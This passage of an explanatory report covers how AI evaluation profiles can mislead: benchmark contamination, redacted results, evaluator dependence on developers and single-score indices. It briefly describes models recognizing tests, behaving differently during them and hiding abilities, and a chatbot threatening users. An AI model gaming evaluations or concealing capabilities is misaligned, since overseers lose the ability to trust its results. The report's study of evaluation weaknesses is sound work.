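A design studio could use the second row almost as it stands, after checking that its projects resemble the ones in the test. An official worried about hackers or biological weapons would find most of the important entries in the last column. That official could use the profile to identify which tests to ask for, but not to decide whether to restrict Fable 5. Until the results arrive, the median of several forecasts is a better guide than one adviser's guess.

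The fourth row also shows how the profile could change even if Fable 5 doesn't. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and to treat searches those models can do as low risk. As competing models improve, some requests should move from the blocked group to the low-risk group.

### When developers learn to perform for the test

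Issues in Science and Technology argues that AI oversight is caught in a *measurement trap*. When a measure becomes a target, people work to improve their results on it, and it stops tracking what they wanted to know. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975. In a notorious later example, Volkswagen programmed cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

AI developers can make test results misleading by accident. OpenAI disclosed that parts of several benchmarks had ended up in GPT-4's training data. Models can also recognize some tests and behave differently during them, even if no one told them to. A profile based on such tests would overstate how useful or safe a system is, and it would understate any ability the model hid during a test.

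The essay goes too far in describing models as adapting during testing. A released model's internal settings normally stay fixed during a test, so most of the adaptation happens when the developer trains the next version. That gives evaluators time to replace questions. Gray Swan publishes safety results for 78 model releases in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data.

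Keeping test questions private doesn't help if a model recognizes the general style of a test. The essay therefore recommends several separate measures, regular independent reviews of the tests, and monitoring after release. If a model's benchmark scores rise but its results on real work don't, the benchmark has probably stopped being informative. Trials of real tasks are harder to game, since a system that does well on a fair sample of a hospital's own cases has done what the hospital wanted.

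It is also hard to tell how much a developer has tuned its models to benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 on the company's own index, but by 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible explanation METR gives is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Another is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

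### Evaluators who need a developer's permission

Outsiders can test a released product, but they need the developer's help to test it before release or without safeguards. A developer can refuse, delay or attach conditions. Evaluators who want to be invited back may hesitate to publish unfavorable results.

Evaluators also face obstacles after they find a flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are and decide alone when to fix them. Researchers without contacts at these companies may have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak. The programs that pay for reports about biological and chemical weapons require researchers to sign nondisclosure agreements, and testing a model for harmful answers can violate its terms of use.

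Having several evaluators with different funders would make it harder for a developer to pick a lenient one. Governments could also legally require developers to give evaluators access. Casper and colleagues favour rules that require disclosure, and cite Microsoft's failure to publish a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. OpenAI now calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release, though they would test its own models too.

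### Results that the public can't see

Secrecy weakens a profile because readers can't check it. The US benchmark is classified, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

A public version can mislead without being false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

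Some details should stay secret, such as a working jailbreak or instructions for making a virus. As a partial solution, METR's terms allowed it to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The US government could similarly state which kinds of test it ran and whether it tried other models. Readers would still have to trust the tester, but they would know which claims they couldn't check.

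### Officials who misread the profile

Busy officials may look for one number and ignore the conditions beside it, but a single score hides trade-offs. Suppose an index averaged how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. A model that refused 98% of harmful requests and answered 62% of harmless ones would score 80%. A model with those two figures reversed would get the same score, although the first would frustrate customers and the second would help attackers.

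The worked profile has no overall score for this reason, but readers can misinterpret a table too. They might treat "unknown" as "no", or see 15.8% on freelance projects and conclude that Fable 5 fails at all professional work. Vafa and colleagues' survey suggests that people generalize this way from a single answer. A short note beside each result could list the conclusions it does not support, though experiments with confident wording show that tone can influence people more than content does.

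Researchers could test the profile format before anyone relies on it. They could give one group of officials a profile and another the developer's system card, and ask both to predict how the model would do on tasks they had not seen. The more useful document would be the one whose readers made more accurate predictions. The same experiment could compare ways of marking an unknown, such as a blank cell, a written warning or a range of forecasts.
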